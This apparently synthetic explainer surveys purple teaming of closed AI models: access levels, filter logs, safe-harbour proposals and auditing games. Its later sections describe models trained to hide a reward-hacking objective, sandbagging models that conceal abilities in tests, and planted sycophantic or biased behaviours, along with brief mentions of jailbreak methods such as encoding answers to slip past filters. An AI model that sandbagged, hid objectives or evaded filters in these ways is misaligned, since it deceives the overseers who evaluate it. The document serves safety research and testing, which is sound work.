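# Purple teaming of proprietary AI models: how outside attackers and inside defenders work together when access is limited

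## What does purple teaming mean when the target is an AI model?

Purple teaming is a way of testing a system's security in which attackers and defenders work together. The attackers are called the red team and the defenders the blue team, and purple is the mix of the two colours. The practice comes from computer security, where the system is usually an organisation's network. When the system is an AI model, the attackers try to make it produce harmful output or take harmful actions, and the defenders build, run and repair the safeguards meant to prevent this. Outsiders who attack a commercial model can often do little more than send it prompts and read the replies, and they depend on someone inside the company for anything else.

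### From war games to joint exercises

*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces red teaming to US military simulations of the 1960s, in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. The red side played the adversary and tried to compromise a system, while the blue side defended it and had to close the gaps. Computer security later adopted both roles. A red team breaks into an organisation's systems with the organisation's permission, and a blue team watches the network, responds to intrusions and patches holes.

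Attackers and defenders seem to have worked together this way before the term "purple teaming" existed. The CyberWire, a security news outlet, published a first-hand account of how US Army defenders prepared for Titan Rain, an intrusion campaign against the military's unclassified network. They copied the whole network onto a test range in San Antonio, installed their defensive plan on the copy and told their own red team to break through using Titan Rain's methods. The Army's leadership let the defenders put the plan on the real network only after the red team had failed.

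More commonly, the red team worked apart from the defenders, often in secret, and delivered a report at the end. Blue teams often struggled to turn such reports into better detection, according to the security vendor Plurilock's glossary. Dale (2019), in *Red, Blue and Purple Teams*, a whitepaper for the training organisation SANS, argued that a red team that always gets in is failing, because its job is to make break-ins harder. He described one joint engagement in which the blue team shared its screen with the red team, and the two established within ten minutes that a suspected hole was a false alarm, which would have taken hours if they had worked apart. They also went through the logs of a crashing payment platform together, found a real vulnerability and got it patched.

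That is a single anecdote in a paper that a security company sponsored, but the mechanism is plausible. Attackers who work alongside the defenders can repeat an attack as often as needed. The defenders can change a setting, ask for the attack again and learn the same day whether the fix works, rather than waiting for the next test as they would if they had only a report.

Nobody seems to know exactly when the name appeared. Plurilock dates the idea to the early 2010s, while Black Hat MEA's *The philosophy of purple* says the term first appeared in military cyber circles about a decade ago. It was in use by November 2016, when an article on the "purple team pentest" was published (a pentest, or penetration test, is a commissioned break-in). The security writer Daniel Miessler argued against that article in *Purple Team Pentests Mean You're Failing at Red and Blue*, saying that a red team which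 keeps its knowledge from the blue team has misunderstood its purpose, so sharing needs no special label. Elsewhere Miessler called purple teaming a function that links the two teams, and advised any company with a dedicated purple team to fix its red and blue teams instead. *The Purple Team*, a page from the vendor SCYTHE, says the term can mean a standing group of staff but far more often means an exercise.

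Banking supervisors have written the most exact rules for purple teaming. The European Central Bank (ECB) oversees TIBER-EU, a framework for simulated attacks on financial institutions. It issued guidance on purple teaming after more than 75 such tests, according to ECB's *Publication of TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Best Practices* (2022). Under the current version, ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025), the red team first attacks in secret for at least twelve weeks. Within ten weeks after that phase ends, the red team and the defenders together review selected weaknesses, untested scenarios and planned repairs.

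Attackers and defenders work together during the attack itself only as a last resort, for example when the defenders keep catching the attackers and the test would otherwise stall. In one form of this, called "catch-and-release", the defenders report each detection over a dedicated channel, the attackers confirm that the activity is theirs, and the defenders unblock the machine or account so the test can continue. The ECB insists that none of this replaces the secret phase. Defenders who know an attack is coming can learn a great deal, but their reactions are poor evidence of how they would handle a surprise attack.

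### The vocabulary of testing a model

The UK regulator Ofcom describes red teaming a generative model as "attacking" it with a range of prompts to see whether it can generate harmful content. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) offers a working definition of AI red teaming as structured testing for flaws, typically in a controlled environment and together with the developer. By this definition, AI red teaming already involves some of the collaboration between attackers and defenders that characterizes purple teaming.

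*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about computer-security red teams. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, which in computer security is when the two sides agree on **rules of engagement** covering scope, methods, limits, legal protection and reporting. A typical rule would let testers attack a model's filters from marked accounts but forbid them to touch other customers' data.

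A **closed model** is a proprietary model whose developer does not publish its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) characterises closed models by how users reach them, which is through an API (an interface for sending requests from a program) or another proprietary interface. GPT-4 is an example. Meta's Llama models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download and inspect their weights.

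What a tester can do depends on access, which comes in roughly three grades:

- **Black-box access** is the ability to send inputs and read outputs, and nothing more. A tester wraps a forbidden request in a role-play story and sees whether the model answers.
- **Grey-box access** adds some internal information or functions, such as logs, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) or token probabilities, the model's own odds for each next fragment of text. With these odds the tester can see that a refusal was very nearly an answer.
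- **White-box access** opens up the weights and internal computations. A tester can then calculate which small changes to a prompt make a harmful reply likelier, and automate the search.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) lists full access to the model as one advantage a developer's own red team has over real adversaries. This advantage is limited because white-box attacks computed on an open-weight model sometimes also work on a closed one, as *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out.

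**Safeguards** are the measures that keep a model from causing harm: training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring use and banning accounts. One example is a filter that checks each reply and blocks instructions for making a nerve agent. Safeguards also make it harder to measure what a model can do, because testers can't tell from a refusal whether the model lacks the dangerous knowledge or is withholding it. Testers therefore sometimes ask for a **helpful-only model**, a version that the developer did not train to refuse harmful requests. They ask that version how to make a nerve agent and judge how good the answer is.

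A **checkpoint** is a saved version of a model from one point in its training. OpenAI gave outside evaluators access to early checkpoints of GPT-5. In its account of its red-teaming methods, OpenAI acknowledges that the version testers receive can change what they find. One reason, according to *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, is that late fine-tuning can introduce new vulnerabilities, which a test of an earlier version will miss.

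The usual score is the **attack success rate**, the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wanted. If 30 attempts out of 200 work, the rate is 15 per cent. The rate means little without details of how the test was set up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that results can shift significantly with factors such as the make-up of the red team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools. It also warns that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low, particularly when the team had limited access or resources.

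The blue team is harder to identify at an AI company than at a bank. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teaming for generative AI, found no clear line between red team and blue team work, and companies often expected red teamers to propose fixes as well. It also found that when defence teams saw the list of planned attack types too early, they reinforced the system against exactly those types, which made the red team's attacks less effective. The ECB's argument for a secret phase therefore seems to apply quite well to AI.

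### One name, several practices

AI sources use "purple teaming" for at least four things, and only some of them involve two groups of people.

The usage closest to computer security describes how attackers and defenders are organised. A slide deck hosted by the US National Academies sums up purple teaming in the word "collaborate" and lists combined goals and repeated rounds among its features. CalypsoAI's *Purple Teaming* (2024), a vendor's glossary entry, extends the term to attacks on AI models, but it describes one group attacking and the other responding, and doesn't mention the groups sharing anything. Most security practitioners would probably call that an ordinary red-against-blue exercise.

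In December 2023, Meta announced a collection of tools called Purple Llama in *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development*. It borrowed the colour from cybersecurity to convey that developers need both to attack and to defend. For attack, the first release had benchmarks that measured how often a language model suggested insecure code and how readily it helped with cyberattacks. For defence, it had Llama Guard, a model that checks inputs and outputs for risky content. *Can LLMs be Fooled?*, a 2024 survey by Abdali, He and colleagues, still used the Purple Llama benchmark for insecure code as its example of purple teaming. But developers can download and use the tools without ever speaking to an attacker, and Meta built them for open models, where limited access is not a problem.

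In recent machine-learning papers, purple teaming often means a training loop. *PIPETTE* (2026) describes one for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page. An attacking model writes candidate injections $d_{\mathrm{adv}}$ while the agent works on a user's task $t_u$. Whenever a candidate gets the agent to carry out the attacker's task $t_{\mathrm{adv}}$ instead, the defender adds the triple $(t_u, t_{\mathrm{adv}}, d_{\mathrm{adv}})$ to a training set. The agent then trains on that set, with a reward that depends on both resisting the injection and finishing the user's task.

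*PIPETTE* calls this purple teaming because the defender keeps the successful attacks from every step of the attacking model's training. Studies meant only to measure the attack discard them and evaluate the finished attacker. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) uses the term in much the same way, for a cycle of generating attacks, fine-tuning on them and attacking again. Both "teams" in such a cycle can be programs that one research group controls, so nobody has to negotiate access or decide what to disclose.

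The oldest of these AI usages treats purple teaming as a job within a development project. *Color Teams for Machine Learning Development* (Kalin, Noever and Ciolino, 2021) adapts a colour wheel from software security to the staff of a machine-learning project. The yellow team builds the model, the red team attacks it and the blue team works out defences. The mixed-colour teams pass knowledge between these three. Orange teaches the builders about attacks, green works the lessons into the design, and purple turns each successful attack into a defensive strategy and draws up a standard set of attacks for later testing. Everyone works for the developer, and one person may belong to several teams.

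Kalin and colleagues also noted that a security patch for a model "may look a lot like a new model", a complication mostly absent from computer security. A developer might adjust a filter in an afternoon, but retraining takes longer and can change behaviour unrelated to the attack. Same-day fixes, which make joint work attractive on a network, are therefore possible for only some of a model's safeguards.

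The colours vary between schemes. Abdali and colleagues use "green teaming" to mean looking for cases where seemingly unsafe output serves a good purpose, such as deliberately flawed code for teaching. The researcher Aviv Ovadya introduced the term "violet teaming" in 2023 to mean finding out how a system might harm an institution or public good, then using the same system to build defences for that institution or good.

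### Outside attackers and an inside contact

From here on, purple teaming means the organisational arrangement as it applies to a closed model. The red team consists wholly or partly of **outside testers**, people or organisations that the developer does not employ. The blue team works for the developer. An **inside contact** links the two teams. This designated employee has access to the model and acts for the testers, for instance by checking the logs to see which filter stopped an attack. An **embedded evaluator**, by contrast, is an outside tester who works within the developer's premises or systems, has access close to an employee's, and can check the logs without asking.

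*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) suggests using internal red teams when intellectual property or legal considerations make external testing impractical. These constraints are also a reason to use an employee as a go-between, so that outsiders can choose the attacks while the sensitive material stays with the employee.

No early source appears to call this arrangement purple teaming, though some describe the practice. Before GPT-4's release in March 2023, OpenAI gave outside experts early versions of the model and versions with unfinished safeguards, so they could test the protections while its staff were still building them. The Frontier Model Forum (2023), an industry body, describes this as external red teaming. ControlPlane, a security firm, describes similar work for OpenAI, which began with live checkpoints and changed as OpenAI adapted its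 safeguards to the testers' findings.

Governments do this too. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes specialists who look for vulnerabilities in leading models and help the developers strengthen the safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes its work with that institute and its American counterpart as collaboration. A search for "purple teaming" mostly turns up training loops and toolkits, while the evidence on outside attackers working with inside defenders appears under names like "external testing" and "voluntary collaboration".

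## What can outside testers of a closed model not see or do?

An outside tester with an ordinary account can send a closed model a prompt, read the reply and try again. The developer keeps nearly everything else private, including the training data, the record of what the filters blocked and any sign of how close the model came to answering differently. Much testing needs none of this information, but some tests are impossible without it, and the meaning of some results depends on facts that only the developer has.

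Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, studied how much the missing access matters in practice. They sorted access to a language model into five types: sampling from it (sending prompts and reading outputs), fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying its internals, and having background material such as training data or earlier snapshots. They then checked which types of access 66 AI safety papers had used, and interviewed 12 researchers. Only six of the papers relied on an API alone. In 32, the researchers worked on models that they or their employer had built, and 22 used open models. Five of the 15 papers that evaluated models' abilities or safety relied on an API alone, but none of the papers that studied a model's inner workings did.

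The sample starts from the publications of five AI companies and research groups, so it leans towards people with inside access, and it dates from April 2023. But the interviews support the same conclusion. Seven of the 12 researchers, all based mainly at universities, said a lack of access could decide whether a project went ahead. Some also said there was still a lot to learn from prompts and replies, which is encouraging for red teams, because they work mostly with these.

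### Which test each missing item rules out

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, matched testing techniques to the access they require. They added **outside-the-box access** to the usual black-, grey- and white-box grades. This is information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the system, which a tester can lack even with access to the model's weights.

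Token probabilities are probably the least sensitive item on the list. A tester who can see them can steer an attack by changing a word in the prompt, keeping the change if it makes a reply opening with "Sure" more likely, and repeating. Without them, the tester learns only whether the attack worked. Some outsiders do get partial access. In 2024 OpenAI gave API users the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens, according to Mozilla.

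Gradients and activations are much harder for outsiders to get. Gradients measure how a small change to the input would shift the output, and testers with white-box access can use them to search automatically for attack prompts. These prompts often look like gibberish, and a person typing ordinary sentences would almost never find them. Outsiders can partly work around this by reusing attacks developed on open models. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks against GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from open models.

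There is no such workaround for activations, the intermediate values that a model computes while producing a reply. Casper and colleagues give the example of a tester who worries that a model will pander to users' politics. With black-box access, the tester can only try many conversations and look for pandering. A finite number of prompts can reveal a failure but can't rule one out. With activations, the tester can train a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal state whether the user has come across as conservative or liberal. If the classifier can't do it, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics and so can't pander to them.

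This argument depends on tools that were immature when both papers appeared. One researcher whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed was fairly sure that no method for interpreting models was yet good enough to support confident claims about safety. In 2023, access to a closed model's activations would have been more useful for research than for a red team with a deadline.

Fine-tuning matters more directly to a red team. Refusal training often hides a dangerous ability without removing it, and further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo most of the refusal training. A tester who can fine-tune the model can therefore find out which abilities the refusals hide, and what someone who stole the weights could do. Some developers offer fine-tuning through an API, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.5, but researchers complained to Bucknall and Trager that they couldn't tell which algorithm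 the service used. Others ended their projects because they had no practical way to fine-tune a large enough model.

A helpful-only version would answer the same question with less work. A base model, which has been through the main training but not the later stages that turn it into an assistant, isn't a good substitute. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* warns that models without this later training are harder to use and generally don't show their full capabilities. A red team with only the base model might underestimate how dangerous it is.

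Outsiders also miss the checkpoints that a developer never releases. OpenAI's paper compares four stages at which a red team might get a model, and each of them hides something:

| Version the testers get | What they can test | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, no safeguards | Early capabilities, in time to influence later training | The full extent of the model's capabilities; how safe the product will be |
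| Before release, some safeguards | Refusals, and abilities that later training added | How safe the product will be |
| Before release, safeguards on both the model and the system around it | Some of the system's filters as well | Possibly account enforcement, and how the company detects and responds to misuse |
| After release | The whole system as users meet it, including enforcement | The chance to find problems before users do |

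An outsider without a special arrangement gets only the access in the last row. They cannot run tests whose results could delay or change a release, or try the same attack on the versions before and after a repair to see whether the repair stopped it. Developers decide who gets the earlier versions, and according to Mozilla, even the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) had failed to get some of them by 2024.

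The lack of access to full reasoning traces has become a larger gap since most of this literature appeared. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers often show users only a summary or nothing. A tester who could read the whole trace could check whether a refusal came from recognising a harmful request or from misreading a harmless one, and whether the reasoning mentioned that the prompt looked like a test. Asking the model to explain itself afterwards is a poor substitute because, as Casper and colleagues point out, such explanations tend not to match how the model arrived at its answer. The trace may not match perfectly either, but it is better evidence than an explanation produced on request.

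Without the training data, testers can't check whether it included the questions in a safety test, which would make a good score meaningless. They also can't look for text that someone planted there to corrupt the model. One researcher interviewed by Bucknall and Trager couldn't tell whether a model's worrying behavior after its final training was a new tendency produced by that training or was copied from something in its data. The two call for different responses. Audits of LAION-5B, an open dataset used to train image generators, found racist material and images of child sexual abuse, but nobody outside the companies can run the same audit on a closed model's data. As a possible compromise, Bucknall and Trager mention letting researchers ask, a limited number of times, whether a given piece of text was in the data.

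Internal documents would mostly help outsiders avoid wasted effort. A red team that has read the developer's own test results can focus on what the developer didn't test. Even basic facts about how the model was trained can help. Bucknall and Trager cite a researcher who published an explanation of one model's odd behaviour on the assumption that the developer had trained it with human feedback. The researcher later heard from several credible sources that it had not, which undermined the explanation. Outsiders also have to guess which attacks are common, because they lack records of use. Mozilla found in 2024 that none of the six developers it examined shared any information about trends in how people used their models.

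### Filter decisions and the same 2 per cent

The record of what the filters blocked may be the most important item for joint work between attackers and defenders.

Suppose that a tester runs one attack 1,000 times and gets 20 harmful answers, an attack success rate of 2 per cent. The model might comply 2 per cent of the time, with no filter behind it. Or it might comply 40 per cent of the time, while a filter on its output stops 95 per cent of the harmful answers before they reach the tester. If $c$ is the rate at which the model complies and $f$ is the share of harmful answers that the filter stops, the success rate $s$ is

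$$s = c\,(1 - f)$$

This gives $s = 0.02 \times 1 = 0.02$ without the filter and $s = 0.40 \times 0.05 = 0.02$ with it. More attempts let the tester measure $s$ more precisely, but they can't determine the two unknown factors from one equation.

Suppose the filter fails, perhaps because an attacker gets the model to answer in a code that the filter doesn't recognise. The model that never had a filter still gives 2 harmful answers in 100, but the other now gives 40. The repairs differ too. If the model complies 2 per cent of the time on its own, adding a filter is an obvious next step. If it complies 40 per cent of the time, its refusal training barely works against this attack, and the defenders should probably start there rather than try to raise the filter's catch rate from 95 per cent to 97.

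An outsider can sometimes guess from the wording whether a filter or the model blocked an answer. A stock error message suggests a filter, and a refusal in the model's usual style suggests the model. But a developer can word the two alike. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes how hard it is to tell whether a check on the input caught the prompt, the model declined to answer, or the user interface cut off the reply. Casper and colleagues likewise object that black-box access prevents testers from studying the filters separately from the rest of the system. An inside contact with access to the logs could count the blocked answers and identify the cause in an afternoon.

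Filters can also change a prompt before it reaches the model. Mozilla cites the image generators DALL-E and Gemini, where a hidden component added text to users' prompts to request diversity among the people pictured. Anyone testing those systems saw responses to the altered prompt rather than their own.

### Silent updates and rate limits

Closed models can change while people are testing them. In 2024, most of the developers that Mozilla examined were not open enough about which version of a model a researcher was using. Google did better than most by offering fixed versions of Gemini and publishing an end date for each. But even when a model is fixed, the filters around it can change, and a deployed system may have many filters at once.

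An outside tester can't easily tell whether a developer has fixed a reported flaw. Suppose the tester reports an attack that works 2 per cent of the time, waits a week and tries it another 50 times without success. If nothing had changed, the probability of all 50 attempts failing would still be $0.98^{50}$, or about 36 per cent. The tester would need roughly 150 failures in a row to bring that probability below 5 per cent. Even then, the tester would have to ask someone inside the company whether the developer had retrained the model, adjusted a filter or merely put the tester's account under closer watch.

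Outside testers may struggle to run 150 attempts for each of several hundred attacks, because developers cap the number of requests an account can send in a given time and charge for each one. A doctoral student working on evaluation methods told Bucknall and Trager that such experiments get expensive, especially for anyone who wants statistically significant results. Developers can relax these limits. For a public red-teaming event at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, four of them supplied special APIs that had high rate limits and didn't ban users for offensive prompts.

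### Terms of service and the safe-harbour proposal

DEF CON's organisers needed that protection because red teaming routinely breaks developers' terms of use. Developers forbid users to generate violent, hateful or otherwise harmful content, but red teams test safeguards by trying to generate it. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and Inflection all prohibited many of the techniques used in published safety research. A company that catches someone breaking its terms can close the account or sue.

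Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney suspending the most. They describe one case in detail. Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning, which cost hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new one. The paper's wider evidence comes from informal discussions among the co-authors and their colleagues, some of whom chose milder topics or showed their results only to close contacts for fear of reprisal. Longpre and colleagues admit that this sample is imperfect. It leaves out anyone the rules deterred entirely, so it could understate the problem as easily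 as overstate it.

Lawsuits seem a more remote risk. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows companies to sue people who access a computer without authorisation, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows suits against people who get around technical protections on copyrighted works. But the Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that someone entitled to use a database doesn't break that law by using it for an improper purpose. Mozilla reasons that a researcher who gets harmful output by prompting a model through a legitimate account has arguably only breached the terms of service. No court had settled the question for AI models when Mozilla wrote. The US Department of Justice has said since 2022 that prosecutors shouldn't charge good-faith security research, but this doesn't bind companies, and it's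 unclear whether coaxing a chatbot into hate speech counts as security research.

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two voluntary commitments. A **legal safe harbour** is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the company's disclosure policy. A **technical safe harbour** is a promise not to suspend their accounts, or at least to reinstate them after a transparent appeal. In return, researchers would test only in-scope systems, leave other people's data alone, report their findings promptly and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

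A malicious user could claim to be a researcher, and developers would struggle to tell the two apart. Longpre and colleagues therefore propose judging people by their conduct after the fact, so that anyone who broke the rules would lose the protection. For account access, universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse. Longpre and colleagues insist that the company must not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic both were under their policies at the time. They also acknowledge that a company can waive only its own claims, so a developer's promise would not protect a researcher from prosecution if generating certain images is a crime.

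OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety after it saw a draft of the proposal, though the authors still found the scope ambiguous. All of these policies are described as they stood in early 2024, and companies can change their terms at any time, so a tester in 2026 should go by the current text and, better still, get written permission. A safe harbour protects testers without expanding their black-box access, so they can measure the 2 per cent but can't see what causes it.

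### Why developers hold back, and what outsiders have that insiders lack

Developers have some good reasons for limiting access. The weights are worth stealing, and a thief may not need to download them. According to Bucknall and Trager, someone with full access to a model's activations can reconstruct the weights approximately without great difficulty. A competitor can use even ordinary replies to train a cheaper imitation. Each function that a developer adds for researchers also gives attackers another possible way in.

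Sharing usage logs could expose private things that people tell chatbots and expect to stay private. Developers withhold training data partly because it may contain copyrighted or even illegal material, and several developers were already facing lawsuits over it. Deeper access also costs money. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* points out that versions without safeguards may not exist by default, so someone has to build and maintain them.

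Casper and colleagues think developers can manage the risk of leaks. Auditors could run their analyses on the developer's own servers through an API that doesn't let them copy the weights, or work in a secure room on the developer's premises, under confidentiality agreements like those that financial auditors sign. They suggest that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since rival companies regularly try to hire them. But they concede that nobody yet knows how to design an API that is both secure and flexible enough for serious testing. These measures also do little to address cost or users' privacy.

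Mozilla notes that a developer who controls access can also favour research that suits its priorities or doesn't threaten its business. It's hard to say how often this happens, because companies often don't tell applicants why they were turned down.

Many of these objections are to handing over material, and they are weaker when the developer only answers a question about it. A developer that would never release its logs might let an employee report that the filter had stopped 380 harmful answers out of 400. Much of the appeal of an inside contact is that they may be able to share such facts.

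Outside testers do have the advantage of working from the same position as most real attackers. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, give this as one reason every auditor should get at least black-box access. If a tester prompts the deployed system and gets instructions for a weapon, that proves the system produces them. A worrying line of code or an odd pattern in the activations is weaker evidence, because it may never affect what users see. The same black-box test also works on different models, keeps working after the developer changes how it trains them, and is cheap enough to repeat.

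Casper and colleagues reply that deeper access finds more problems even in a system that the public will only use as a black box. They have a point, since attackers who compute their prompts on open models already use white-box methods. But the two papers disagree less than they might seem to. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests have blind spots and often need supplementing with things like token probabilities. They doubt that auditors usually need access to the developer's whole training process, because auditors couldn't tailor a test to the details of every system. Outsiders are well placed, and in some ways best placed, to find out whether the product misbehaves today, but poorly placed to find out why it misbehaves or what would happen if one of its safeguards failed.

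Outside testing can become less realistic when the developer promises not to suspend a tester's account. The tester can continue long after a real attacker would have been banned, so the attack may look easier than it is, and the test can't show how well the bans work.

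## How much more do testers find with deeper access?

Researchers use an **auditing game** to measure how much deeper access helps. They plant a flaw in a model and ask testers, who don't know what it is, to find it. Different teams, or the same team at different stages, get different tools. Unlike in a real audit, the organisers know the right answer, so they can count both misses and false alarms.

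### Anthropic's hidden-objective game

Much of the later work builds on a game from Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave a model a reward-hacking objective, meaning it aimed for high scores from the system grading its answers, even when the highest-scoring answer wasn't the best one. They then trained it to conceal this. Four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) add in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the team limited to an API missed the objective, while a team with the model's weights and training data found it.

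This is what we would expect from Casper and colleagues' argument for white-box access, but it is weak evidence because only one team was limited to the API. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was going to fail, there was a 25 per cent chance that it would be the API team.

Testers also got the weights and the training data together, although a developer could grant them separately. The model learned the objective in training, so the training data may well have contained traces of it, and searching text for them takes no knowledge of a model's internals. The result therefore doesn't show whether an outside tester would need the weights or would only need an employee willing to search the data.

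### The UK game on deliberate underperformance

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game that the UK AI Security Institute organised. A model is **sandbagging** when it conceals its true abilities in a test. A developer who trusted the low score might release the model with too few safeguards.

Here the red team built the models, and the blue team stood in for outside evaluators and judged them. Each team had three or four people. Two of the five models underperformed in some tests, and the red team could restore their full ability, which proved they had it. The other three were harmless. Anthropic's game included no harmless models, so it couldn't measure how often its teams would have wrongly flagged one.

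The blue team had the weights from the start. In the first stage, it had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, but it couldn't train the models. In the second stage, it had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune them. To classify a model correctly, the team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90 per cent or more if the model was sandbagging and at 50 per cent or less if it wasn't.

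| Model | Truth | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, without training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforms on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperforms on one hacking test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The team judged one model correctly in the first stage and two in the second. In the first stage, it also declared Cedar, the worst offender, the only model fit for release. Even the correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, because the team was most suspicious of Oak's results on a reasoning test where the model was performing normally.

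Five models are too few to conclude much from the totals. Tossing a coin for each model would get at most one right about 19 per cent of the time, and at most two right half the time. Taylor and colleagues also think the blue team probably exaggerated its confidence, since the rules rewarded bold answers. The results for each method are more informative.

Black-box methods did badly. The blue team relied mainly on trying many prompts, expecting the right prompt to improve a sandbagging model more than an honest one. But honest models sometimes improved as much or more, even after prompts unrelated to the task. Reading transcripts produced many false alarms. One model, Yew, was a copy of the small, honest model the team used for comparison, padded with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected a bigger model to do better, so Yew's ordinary mistakes looked deliberate.

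The same methods had worked fairly well in an earlier trial game, in which the red team made only a minimal effort. In that game, the blue team spent 40 person-hours, caught one of two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and flagged none of the harmless ones. Black-box testing may therefore be enough to find flaws that nobody has tried to hide.

The main white-box method was a deception probe, a simple classifier that scores a model's activations as honest or deceptive. Its scores for Cedar were clearly raised across many tests, and no other model showed the same pattern. This result was right, but the blue team understandably didn't trust the probe enough to use it. The probe also gave high scores when Baobab used double negatives or repeated the options in a multiple-choice question, and it gave no useful signal on Oak.

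After the game, both teams tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can label. Some features in Cedar and Oak looked suspicious, such as one for acknowledging possible errors. But in the ordinary Llama model that both came from, the most active feature during the tests was about refusing unethical requests. The model hadn't refused anything, so a blue team that saw this feature might well have accused an honest model.

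### Gains from fine-tuning and from helpful-only versions

Fine-tuning made the biggest difference in the UK game. The blue team trained each suspect repeatedly on a single correct answer to a test question, written by a stronger model, except for Yew, which it had no time to train. Cedar's scores rose sharply, always to at least its true level, and the gains roughly matched how much it had been holding back. That moved the team from 25 to 96 per cent.

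The team ran out of time before it could do the same for Oak on the hacking test. When Taylor and colleagues tried it afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, although the model had been concealing only 13. Harmless models improved too, with Baobab gaining 10 points on a hard science test and the honest comparison model gaining 10 on a set of reasoning tasks. Fine-tuning evidently teaches a model something new as well as uncovering what it could already do. The blue team also kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the test itself, which would have inflated every gain a little, including those of the honest models.

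These false alarms are a problem for testers checking whether a model is sandbagging, but much less so for testers measuring how dangerous it could be, who want the highest score a determined attacker could reach. Taylor and colleagues similarly advise developers, for now, to train away possible underperformance rather than rely on detecting it. The case for giving fine-tuning access to red teams that measure dangerous abilities is therefore stronger than the blue team's result of two out of five suggests.

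Fine-tuning on one task does not always improve a model's performance on another. Training Cedar on one science question raised its score on the hacking test by 17 points, but Oak, which underperformed only on that test, improved very little on it after training on examples of other tasks. For a model like Oak, testers would need a correct worked example of the task they were worried about. For open-ended work such as scientific research, perhaps nobody could supply one.

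The blue team also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which is roughly how a developer might turn a finished model into a helpful-only one. Refusals fell to almost zero, but test scores mostly fell too, and the training did not uncover the hidden ability of either sandbagging model. Earlier studies had more success, perhaps because, as Taylor and colleagues note, they often used training examples closer to the tests. A helpful-only model can still underperform, since it can do so without refusing anything.

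That limits what such a version can do, but it is hardly a reason to withhold it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that helpful-only models with the filters switched off give testers a better idea of the upper limit of a dangerous ability and of how much protection the filters provide. In the earlier example of an attack that worked 2 per cent of the time, switching off the filter would show whether the model itself complied 2 or 40 per cent of the time. Charnock and colleagues don't measure how much testers gain. They class access to helpful-only models as black-box access, so a developer could grant it without exposing the model's internals.

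### Better prompting against a view of the internals

Games with human players are hard to repeat because the players know the answer afterwards. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the players with an AI agent and built 56 target models, each with one of 14 concerning behaviours. One model praised everything Anthropic researchers showed it but treated other users normally. Another quietly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, more than 11,000 investigations in total. After each investigation, it submitted ten guesses, and a second AI model judged whether any was right.

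With nothing but ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. Three black-box tools raised this to between 52 and 58 per cent:

- Text completion, the best of the three, drops the chat format and has the model continue a piece of raw text.
- User sampling has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply.
- Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's reply and lets it carry on from there.

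In all three cases, a helper model wrote a varied batch of prompts for the agent. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same tools did no better than chat.

The white-box tools did worse. On the easiest group of targets, they raised the average success rate from 40 to 47 per cent. On the models trained most thoroughly not to confess, they lowered it by nearly 4 points. One tool, which altered the model's activations to make it more honest, cut the overall rate to 22 per cent because the altered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, so the agent followed false leads.

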